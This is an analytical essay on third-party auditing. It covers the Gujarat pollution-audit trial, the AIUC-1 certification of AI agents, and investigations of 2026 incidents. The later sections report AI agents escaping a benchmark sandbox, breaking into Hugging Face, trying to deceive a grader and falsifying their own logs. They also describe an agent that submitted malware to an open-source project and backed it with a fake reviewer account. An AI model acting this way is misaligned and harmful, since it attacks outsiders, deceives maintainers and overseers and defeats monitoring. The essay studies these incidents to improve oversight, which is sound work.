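On paper, the scheme had several safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its certification. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the low price of audits supported this. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors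 and plants said that a plant could buy a report for 10,000 rupees, then about $200. At those prices, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

This arrangement allowed auditor shopping, in which a company looks for the auditor most likely to give it a good report. An audit firm could win business by being known as lenient, while an honest firm had to charge more for a report that plants were less likely to want.

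### What the trial changed

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it. Whatever the report said, the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund the researchers had raised. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The colleges couldn't compete for these plants because they were certified for a different class of plant. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter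 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat measurements at some of the plants under the old rules. The auditors there didn't know this might happen.

### False reports fell, and so did pollution

The legal limit for particulates from a boiler chimney was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. At plants under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. Of the repeat measurements, 59% were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. These differences count against the possibility that the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit because plants were cleaning up just enough to comply.

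Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The new rules reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting probably continued, since 39% of particulate readings under the new rules were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant under the new rules than at one under the old rules, so the improvement didn't depend on better firms joining the scheme. A firm's honest work for one client is therefore weak evidence that it will work honestly for another on different terms.

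About six months after the last audits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules. Nearly all the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which hides this difference. The 0.21 estimate also depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

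The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because the regulator punished extreme violations far more often. It threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

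### What the trial can't separate

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the trial as evidence that audits are more accurate when a common pool pays for them. That fits the results, but it attributes the effect of several changes made together to payment alone. The sample was too small to test each change separately.

| Part of the reform | Why it might help | Evidence on this part alone |
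|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant can't pick a lenient auditor or drop a strict one | None |
| Flat fee from a central fund | The fee covers real measurements and doesn't depend on the result | None |
| Repeat measurements | A false reading may come to light | Weak: firms with a recent repeat check reported more accurately at plants under the old rules, but not at plants under the new ones |
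| Pay for accuracy | An auditor earns more for a truthful reading | Moderate: reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this began, with no such jump under the old rules |

The evidence on pay for accuracy isn't experimental, because every auditor under the new rules became eligible for it at the same time. Anything else that changed for them that year could also explain the result.

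Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent readings. Auditors known for leniency would still win next year's contracts if assignment weren't random. This is plausible, but the trial didn't test it, so anyone who adopts only one part can't assume that false reports will fall by 80%.

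Gujarat adopted only some of the package. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, but by 2019 it still hadn't begun repeat measurements on site. Its officials read the audit reports instead, but that wouldn't expose an invented measurement that looked plausible. J-PAL notes that plants still pay for the audits, although they no longer choose the auditor or negotiate the fee. Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the scheme and changed nothing, and 3ie lists their lack of existing auditors among the obstacles. India has since issued national audit rules, which allow for "possible random allocation of auditors", according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*.

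### Evidence from other industries

Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies probably had more business at stake.

Auditor shopping can happen even when contracts are small. In studies collected by Raji and colleagues, drivers were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their car. Stations with more chances to sell the driver other services were also more likely to pass cars that should have failed.

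Some evidence also supports inspecting the auditors themselves. The US board that oversees company auditors can inspect some foreign auditors but not others, and one study found that those it could inspect did better audits. Countries that allow inspections may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial.

Evidence on rotating auditors is mixed. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before, but an auditor who stays longer learns more about the client. Gujarat's three-year limit wasn't enough to keep its auditors honest.

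The timing of a check can matter as much as who does it. Across 205 English hospitals, patients found the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place. Gujarat's plants also knew when their auditors were coming and could run their filters that day. Similarly, a model that recognises a test could behave better during it. Unannounced checks partly address the problem in all three cases.

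### Which conditions hold for AI agents

The conflict of interest carries over most easily to audits of AI agents. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) notes that the auditee pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. But an auditor of agents can please a client without reporting anything false. Raji and colleagues describe an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates. HireVue controlled the scope, and the auditor reviewed the documentation of a single assessment without independently testing the data or models. Gujarat's rules fixed which pollutants an auditor had to measure, so a lenient auditor had to falsify readings. Without a fixed scope, a lenient auditor of agents could choose easy tasks, and a second auditor who repeated those tasks would confirm the result.

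Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors. If only three firms can do the work, an operator can stay on good terms with all three, and assigning one at random won't help much. Gujarat's trial had 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that qualified experts on frontier AI are so scarce that excluding everyone with a conflict of interest could leave too few. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals, and most had no external, independent auditor.

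Assigning auditors at random also requires someone with the power to impose it. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that didn't file an audit, yet about 30% of the plants in the trial filed none in a given year. Kernel maintainers can refuse patches and Wikipedia's administrators can block accounts, but neither can make an operator accept an auditor. A large platform could perhaps require operators to accept an assigned auditor as a condition of entry and charge them a fixed fee, much as Gujarat charges its plants. Operators might still not change their agents in response to accurate reports, since the plants that cleaned up were mostly those facing severe penalties, and having a patch ignored is a much milder penalty.

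The biggest difference is in measurement. A second inspector can return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument and compare the reading with a numerical limit in the rules. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch is weak evidence of dishonesty, but in Gujarat the mismatches tended to be in the same direction across hundreds of readings. An agent's conduct also varies. If an agent leaves the disclosure tag off 10% of its patches, two honest testers who each run 100 trials could easily get results eight percentage points apart. The agent may also have a new model or new instructions by the time the second tester arrives, in which case a difference would be weak evidence about the first tester's honesty.

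Vague norms make this problem worse. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Such disagreement can be reduced, since training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent in a randomised trial. But if two auditors disagree about whether an agent "understood" its code, that doesn't show that either was lenient. Paying them for accuracy could be harmful, because each would earn more by guessing the other's opinion than by applying the norm carefully. Repeat checks should probably start with rules that need little interpretation, like the kernel's disclosure tag.

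### What a repeat check would need

The checker could judge the auditor's evidence again or collect new evidence. Judging it again requires stored transcripts of every test run, including the agent's instructions, tool calls and results. They should be stored outside the auditor's control so that the auditor can't delete the runs that went badly. The checker should also have records from the systems the agent acted on, such as the mail server in a test of the disclosure rule. As in Gujarat, the auditor shouldn't know in advance which audits the checker will pick.

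To collect new evidence, the checker needs a fixed version of the agent. That includes the model, its settings and standing instructions, its tools, and whatever was in its memory when the audit began. The operator would have to keep this version runnable for some weeks after the audit, and the checker would have to apply the same dated version of the norm.

Both checks need a second verifier that neither the operator nor the auditor has chosen. It should use a different model and have no access to the first verdict. If two verifiers each miss 20% of violations and their errors are independent, only 4% of violations will get past both. That share rises to close to 20% if the verifiers are copies of one model with the same instructions, and the second will seem to confirm the first. People who know the community's rules have to decide the cases where the verifiers disagree.

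Suppose an auditor tests an agent on 100 patches and reports two missing tags. If a second verifier finds 12 in the same transcripts, the agent's variability can't explain the difference, and someone should ask how the auditor missed ten. If the second verifier agrees with the auditor's count for those transcripts but finds 12 missing tags in 100 new runs, the auditor may have judged its evidence correctly. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that wide, so the verifier should check whether the auditor's tasks were too easy and whether the operator supplied the same version of the agent both times.

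## AIUC-1: certifying agents through accredited auditors

A court ordered Gujarat's plants to file audits. Most companies that sell AI agents face no such order, but some now pay for an audit because business customers want one before they buy. AIUC-1 is a private standard written for this market. It mainly protects the companies that buy agents, though a few of its requirements could also cover a community's norms.

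The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup that also offers insurance for agents, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Schellman (2026), the first audit firm in the scheme, says AIUC developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. Schellman counted more than 60 security chiefs from large companies in the consortium behind AIUC-1, and a later announcement by Sensiba, another audit firm, put the number above 250. The contributors also include companies that sell agents. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, was a "founding technical contributor" before it was certified, and ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, is another contributor. None of these announcements mentions anyone from the communities where agents edit pages or submit code.

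### What the standard requires

The 15 July 2026 release of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six groups. AIUC attached it to its *Response to Consultation* for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Group | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorised scope |
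| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or off-topic output |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent invented facts and unauthorised tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent use of the agent for cyberattacks |

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. The January version, as summarised in LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, had 49 requirements. The two newer requirements cover leaked passwords and keys, and security flaws in code the agent writes.

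Only six of the 51 call for outside testing of the agent's behaviour. In five of these, testers try to manipulate the agent with adversarial inputs and to provoke harmful output, off-topic output, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. The sixth covers further risks that the company has listed for its own agent. All six tests recur at least every three months.

For the other 45 requirements, an auditor mostly inspects evidence. Some of it is paperwork, such as a data breach response plan. For technical safeguards, Sensiba reports that the auditor reviews production code, configuration and logs. For the two requirements on society, a company mainly needs test results from the developer of the underlying model, so it can probably meet them with another company's evidence.

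AIUC shows how inspection and testing fit together with the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The auditor checks the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past tool calls. A tester then tries to make the agent issue the refund. Inspection alone could miss that the agent can get around a limit, and testing alone could miss that somebody switches the limit off on busy days.

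Certified agents haven't all met the same requirements, because AIUC adjusts the list for each agent and treats at least five items as optional, including the ability of users to pause or stop the agent. Other requirements are less demanding than their titles suggest. Under the logging requirement, companies "should" record inputs, processing steps and outputs, but tamper-evident storage and a full record of the agent's chain of actions are only things they "may" add. A second auditor would need both of these to recheck the first auditor's work with any confidence.

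### From scoping to certificate

UiPath announced its certificate on 9 March 2026 (UiPath, 2026). It covered Agents, an assistant called Autopilot, and IXP, which extracts data from documents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes the usual certification steps, and UiPath's own accounts add some details.

The company first decides which agents to submit for certification. Schellman recommends starting with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst possible failures. But in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company chooses what counts as one and which tools and data flows are in scope. The same freedom let HireVue limit its audit to a single assessment.

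AIUC's staff next compare the company's policies and safeguards with the standard and help it add whatever is missing. AIUC then runs the technical tests. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reports that outside evaluators and red teams tested the three products in more than 2,000 risk scenarios, including attempts to extract data and to make agents misuse their tools.

Schellman audited UiPath, checking that it had the required policies, safeguards and technical controls. Under AIUC-1, the audit firm gathers evidence and writes a report, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. Schellman estimates that most companies complete the process in four to eight weeks.

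A buyer still needs the report behind the certificate, because the number of tests is of little use without knowing how many the agent failed and which tasks were tried. ElevenLabs reported 5,835 tests of its voice agents in 14 risk categories. If the tests were spread evenly, each category had about 417. By the 3/n rule, even a category with no failures could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%. The agents that ElevenLabs' customers set up on its platform may also behave differently from the ones tested.

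In its response to the Financial Stability Board, AIUC similarly advises banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use of the agent is properly configured, and that certification doesn't guarantee safety.

### When the agent changes

A certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if the technical tests are repeated at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. A company that replaces its agent's model the day after a test could therefore run the new version for almost three months before an outsider tests it.

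In the meantime, the standard relies on the company's own controls. The company must list the changes that need formal approval, including switching to a new model, materially changing the agent's standing instructions, and adding or removing safeguards. It must also name someone to approve each kind of change and test the changed system internally before release. The July text doesn't require a new outside test after any of these changes.

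For changes that aren't on the list, the standard suggests requiring approval if performance on evaluations moves by 10%. That threshold is too coarse to catch increases in rare violations. If a small edit to the instructions raised an agent's violation rate from 0.1% to 1%, violations would be ten times as common, but the share of runs without violations would fall by less than one percentage point.

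AIUC's advice to banks goes further than its own standard. Its response lists changes that should prompt a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model version, new tools, broader permissions and changes to memory. It also suggests retesting only the parts a change affects. A similar rule for certificates would close most of the three-month gap at a modest cost, if companies reported their changes honestly.

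### How an audit firm joins the scheme

AIUC decides which firms may audit against its standard. Sensiba announced that it had provisional accreditation because a witness audit was under way, and that it would receive full accreditation once it completed that audit to AIUC-1's standards.

In a witness audit, an assessor from the accrediting body watches a firm audit a real client. The assessor checks whether the team follows the rules, asks for enough evidence and draws conclusions that the evidence supports, but doesn't repeat the audit. In Sensiba's case, the assessor presumably works for AIUC or on its behalf. Provisional status is useful because a firm can't show how it audits until someone lets it audit a client.

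One observed audit is a small sample, and the firm knows which audit it is, so it can send its best people and give them extra time. As in Gujarat, good conduct on one audit is weak evidence about later ones. Proficiency tests with planted faults would be a useful addition.

Sensiba named five other firms in the scheme: Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* also offers the audit of operational controls. According to Zeltser, the company seeking certification now picks its own auditor, and the firms compete for repeat business. With seven firms, AIUC could instead assign auditors at random, at least when most of them had staff free. AIUC would still be the only tester of the agent's behaviour, because it runs the technical tests whichever firm does the audit.

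### The older accreditation ladder

Most certification in other industries has an extra level, in which a national accreditation body assesses the certifiers that assess companies. In the United States one such body is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), and in the United Kingdom it is UKAS. Accreditation bodies also evaluate one another under international agreements. The rules for each level come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical standards, the IEC.

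| Standard | Who has to follow it | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Certifiers of management systems | Competence, impartiality and the conduct of audits |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The same certifiers, when the system concerns AI | Extra rules on AI expertise and audit time |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Companies that develop or use AI | How the company manages AI |
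| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | How they evaluate and certify them |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a company's management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which it runs some part of its work. The certificate doesn't cover any particular agent, so a certified company could still sell one that ignores robots.txt files. To get certified, a company goes through a two-stage audit, first of its documents and the system's design and then of how the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*.

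Certifying the agent itself would be closer to product certification under ISO/IEC 17065. AIUC-1 resembles product certification in what it examines, but Zeltser notes that AIUC calls it a standard on its own authority and that no outside accreditation body oversees AIUC.

Sensiba has worked under both arrangements. Before Sensiba could certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, ANAB examined its certification policies and procedures and how it carried them out (Sensiba). ANAB doesn't sell certificates to Sensiba's clients, and ISO/IEC 17011 bars accreditation bodies from doing the work they accredit others to do. AIUC, by contrast, both admits auditors and issues the certificates that their audits support.

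ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 17065 also restrict certifiers from consulting for the companies they certify. AIUC helps a company close its gaps before testing it and issuing the certificate, which would be hard to reconcile with those rules. Schellman says it only assesses and does not consult, although its February announcement listed "certification guidance" among its tasks. Product certifiers in the older accreditation system may write their own schemes, though, so it isn't unusual in itself that AIUC wrote AIUC-1.

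In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government preferred to start by certifying individual professionals rather than accrediting firms, partly because the technical standards for judging a firm's work were still immature. It planned for a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework before professional certification began. On that plan, a certified profession is unlikely in 2026.

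Certified professionals keep their qualifications when they change employers, and testing their skills doesn't require an agreed standard for every kind of agent. But a qualified person may still work for a firm that depends on the client's next contract. Accreditors can examine the firm's safeguards against that pressure, though certification alone didn't keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

### Whether insurance keeps certificates honest

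AIUC combines roles that the older ladder divides among several organisations.

| Role | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the standard | ISO and IEC | AIUC, with contributors |
| Admits auditors | National accreditation body | AIUC |
| Audits policies and controls | Certifier | Accredited audit firm |
| Tests the agent's behaviour | Not part of the certification | AIUC |
| Issues the certificate | Certifier | AIUC |
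| Offers insurance linked to it | Nobody in the scheme | AIUC, with other insurers |

Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. A stricter standard or a harsher test could mean fewer certificates and fewer certified agents to insure. Zeltser compares the scheme to credit ratings paid for by the companies being rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

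AIUC's founders reply that insurance creates the opposite incentive, because an insurer loses money when an agent it wrongly certified causes a loss. A rating agency has no comparable stake in the bonds it rates. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can require companies to take particular steps.

How well this answers the objection depends on who pays the claims. In February 2026 ElevenLabs obtained what TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) called the first insurance policy for an AI agent, with backing from traditional insurers. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* also reports that "leading insurers" offered the cover. If those insurers bear most of the losses, AIUC mainly risks its reputation and the insurers' willingness to work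 with it.

Whether AIUC profits from wrongly passing an agent depends on how much of the resulting loss it bears. To use invented figures, suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying an agent, and wrongly passing it adds a 2% chance of a $10 million claim, an expected loss of $200,000. If AIUC bears the whole loss, it can expect to lose $150,000 overall by passing the agent. If it bears a tenth, its expected loss is only $20,000, so it comes out $30,000 ahead unless the damage to its reputation costs more than that.

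An insurer also needs to know an agent's risk more than it needs that risk to be low. It can still make money on a weak agent by charging a higher premium or excluding the most likely losses from the policy. AIUC could in principle use detailed test results to set accurate terms while giving strong and weak agents the same public certificate. If a company buys the certificate without the insurance, AIUC does not have to pay claims for that agent.

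None of this is evidence that AIUC has certified an agent it should have failed. AIUC also has a reason to be strict, because the security chiefs in its consortium represent the kind of buyers who would stop asking for a certificate they didn't trust. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC's own scheme, in which one company does all the recurring tests.

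The founders' argument would be easier to assess if AIUC published the share of losses it bears, how many applicants failed, and how often certified agents led to claims. Readers would still need to compare a low claims rate with the rate for similar uncertified agents, because careful companies may be more likely to seek certification.

Even if AIUC bears every loss, it has little incentive to check that agents follow community norms. According to TBPN Digest, ElevenLabs' policy covers data leaks and financial losses from invented facts. A volunteer who spends an evening cleaning up after an agent usually has no claim to bring, so the insurer loses nothing.

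### Which requirements could carry a community's norms

In August 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding agent, added AIUC-1 to the certifications on its security page (ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices* (2026)). An open-source maintainer who sees this learns very little about whether the agent discloses its work according to a project's norms.

The nearest requirement, E016, covers disclosure. Companies should tell users when they are dealing with an AI system and when an agent is acting without human oversight, and should put machine-readable labels on AI-generated media and documents. But a maintainer who receives a patch isn't the agent's user, and the text doesn't specify whether a patch counts as a document. An auditor could reasonably pass a coding agent that makes these disclosures to its user but not to the maintainer.

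Requirement A007 is meant to prevent output that violates copyrights or trademarks, which would protect outsiders such as programmers whose code an agent might copy. But its main control is to document the protections that the model's developer provides. One example is a promise to cover legal costs, which protects the agent's customer after a violation but doesn't prevent the copying.

B004 is the clearest sign that AIUC-1 puts the company's interests first. It requires a company to protect its own AI service from scraping, with rate limits and simulated attacks. But AIUC-1 doesn't require the agent to obey the robots.txt files of the websites it visits. The rules against unauthorised actions don't cover this either, because they are about the scope and privileges set for the agent, which a website's owner has no say in.

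An operator could set some controls to enforce a community's rules. D003 calls for rate limits on tools, so an operator could limit an agent to Wikipedia's twenty edits a minute. The operator could also block the editing tool until the Bot Approvals Group had approved the task. But most of the data and privacy requirements protect the customer's information, and the plans for failures mainly cover breaches and harm to customers.

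C005 and C012 are the most promising route for checking that agents follow community norms. Under them, a company lists the risks specific to its agent, sets up safeguards against them, and has outside testers check the agent at least every three months. A company whose agent contributes to open-source projects could add the risk "submits code without the disclosure that the project requires". Testers could then run the agent on private copies of several projects and count how often it omits the disclosure.

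C012 is titled "Third-party testing for customer-defined risk", and the community isn't the customer. The company writes the list of risks and can leave out the entry on community norms, or remove it when the results are embarrassing. A platform with enough bargaining power could require the entry as a condition of access and write it itself. It would also have to insist on seeing the results, since companies must limit what they publish about their systems' configuration and performance under requirement B003.

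## Outside investigations of the 2026 agent break-ins

AIUC-1's testers try to make agents misbehave before customers rely on them, but such tests can do damage themselves. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the UK government's AISI and Irregular, a firm that tests models for AI companies, each reported that agents had acted against outsiders during security tests. Most of the rules the agents broke were laws or test instructions, though one agent also abused an open-source project's code review.

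### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, the "flag". OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. They could install software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, and many began using it to leave messages for one another.

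According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory on 8 July to reach the internet. They found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had already gone to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack.

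### Six days at OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, joined them on contract to METR.

OpenAI gave the outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and a copy of the message board containing more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each set of data. They also couldn't run the main model involved, which was an internal research model.

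METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models, so it depended on OpenAI for both the evidence and the means of analyzing it.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with the investigators on seven questions, including one it had added about whether the benchmark contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets, although the private version had more than 100. It also commented on drafts, and in response the investigators corrected errors and changed emphasis and tone. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. Readers have to trust them on this, but a signed statement about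 what was removed is better than none.

### What the agents were after

Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so this participation rate comes from a group already cooperating to cheat and is weak evidence of how an average agent would behave.

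Many of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could complete through the specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets are like this. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred from it that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool that scorer. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, and an agent could have passed by submitting the computed flag.

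Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as out of scope. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human. No agent alerted one, so an auditor who relied on tips from other agents would have received none.

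### How much of the record they had

Other auditors may find the team's check of its own evidence the most useful part of the investigation. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

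OpenAI then collected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that matched a simple search for the board's address. This time, the investigators traced 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in the collection. At 95% confidence, up to about 4.7% of messages could still have come from agents outside it. The check would also miss an agent that joined the attack without posting on the main board.

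Any auditor can use this method when the party being audited has chosen which logs to hand over and a separate record exists. To check compliance with the kernel's disclosure rule, the auditor could pick an operator's patches at random from the public mailing list and ask for the log for each one.

The team had nearly all the transcripts, but on its third visit it discovered that agents had falsified parts of some of them. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, the log showed a different command from the one the computer had run, or output that the command hadn't produced. All the cases found were small, obvious experiments, apparently aimed at the imagined scorer rather than at people. An earlier search for deception had missed them, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler cases. An agent's own log is weaker evidence if the agent can rewrite it, a problem that tamper-evident logs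 are meant to solve.

The other serious limit was that the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they made mistakes that a competent person probably wouldn't have. One described an attacking agent's malicious code change without making clear that its innocent-looking label was a deception. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also said they couldn't rule out deliberate deception by Sol, though they had seen no specific case of it.

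The team took no money from OpenAI but used OpenAI's model as its main verifier, and that model may have shared blind spots with the agents it was checking. Using another company's model would have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential transcripts.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, and the outside team hadn't seen it beforehand. The two reports agree on the main events and on the internal research model's leading role, but some details differ. Wijk and colleagues mention two working Hugging Face credentials, while OpenAI counts 14, perhaps because they were counting different things.

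The two accounts also describe the agents' motives differently. OpenAI wrote that agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks, and called their actions a by-product of trying to solve the evaluations. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that often thought their task was impossible and wanted to trick whoever graded it. Both kinds of agent are trying to pass a test, but the second is a greater worry for an auditor because it is trying to deceive the grader.

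The larger difference is the period covered. OpenAI's account starts in May, when agents first left one another notes on Artifactory during training. Around 26 May, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked the server offline. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access, fixed the weaknesses it knew of, and restarted the tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focuses on these missed signals.

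The outside team could confirm very little of this. It saw only one transcript from before 6 July, and its investigation did not cover OpenAI's response. Readers therefore have mainly the company's word for what it knew and when. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

It also reported that the research model was being trained while the unintended message board and internet access were available. That training may have taught the model to look for both, but the agreed questions didn't include how the behaviour arose. METR and Redwood have also tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and reported weaknesses in it.

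### A fake reviewer on a real project

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a security challenge on simulated networks 122 times in late July, testing seven models. AISI deliberately left the agents' internet access on so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that normally block cyber misuse. OpenAI (2026) explained that the instructions listed which networks were in scope and named some systems that weren't, but gave no rules for using the internet.

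In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The 21% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 takes such actions, because some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without going out of scope. The runs also weren't independent, since later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left on GitHub.

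In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Reuters (2026) identified the project as myNetwork, a network scanner, and spoke to Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who had been looking for projects to contribute to. Demir noticed that a proposed change contained hidden malware and posted a warning. The agent replied from its own account that the change was harmless. It then opened a second account under the name Lena Brandt, a supposed engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with the first account and press the maintainer to accept the code.

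Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He checked with Claude and stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the change. AISI told him only later that he had been arguing with an AI agent.

Maintainers decide whether to trust a change partly from what other people say about it, so a fake reviewer misleads them. The norm against this would be easy to write as a criterion that an agent must not use a second identity to support its own contribution, but testing agents for it on strangers is much harder to justify.

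AISI's staff weren't watching the runs live. On 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agent from succeeding. It investigated the incident itself and said it intended to have METR review it independently, though the scope of that review was still under discussion.

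### An invented company with a real address

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all compromised outside organisations during testing with the firm Irregular. According to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, all three companies said their models had reached the public internet because of a misconfigured test environment.

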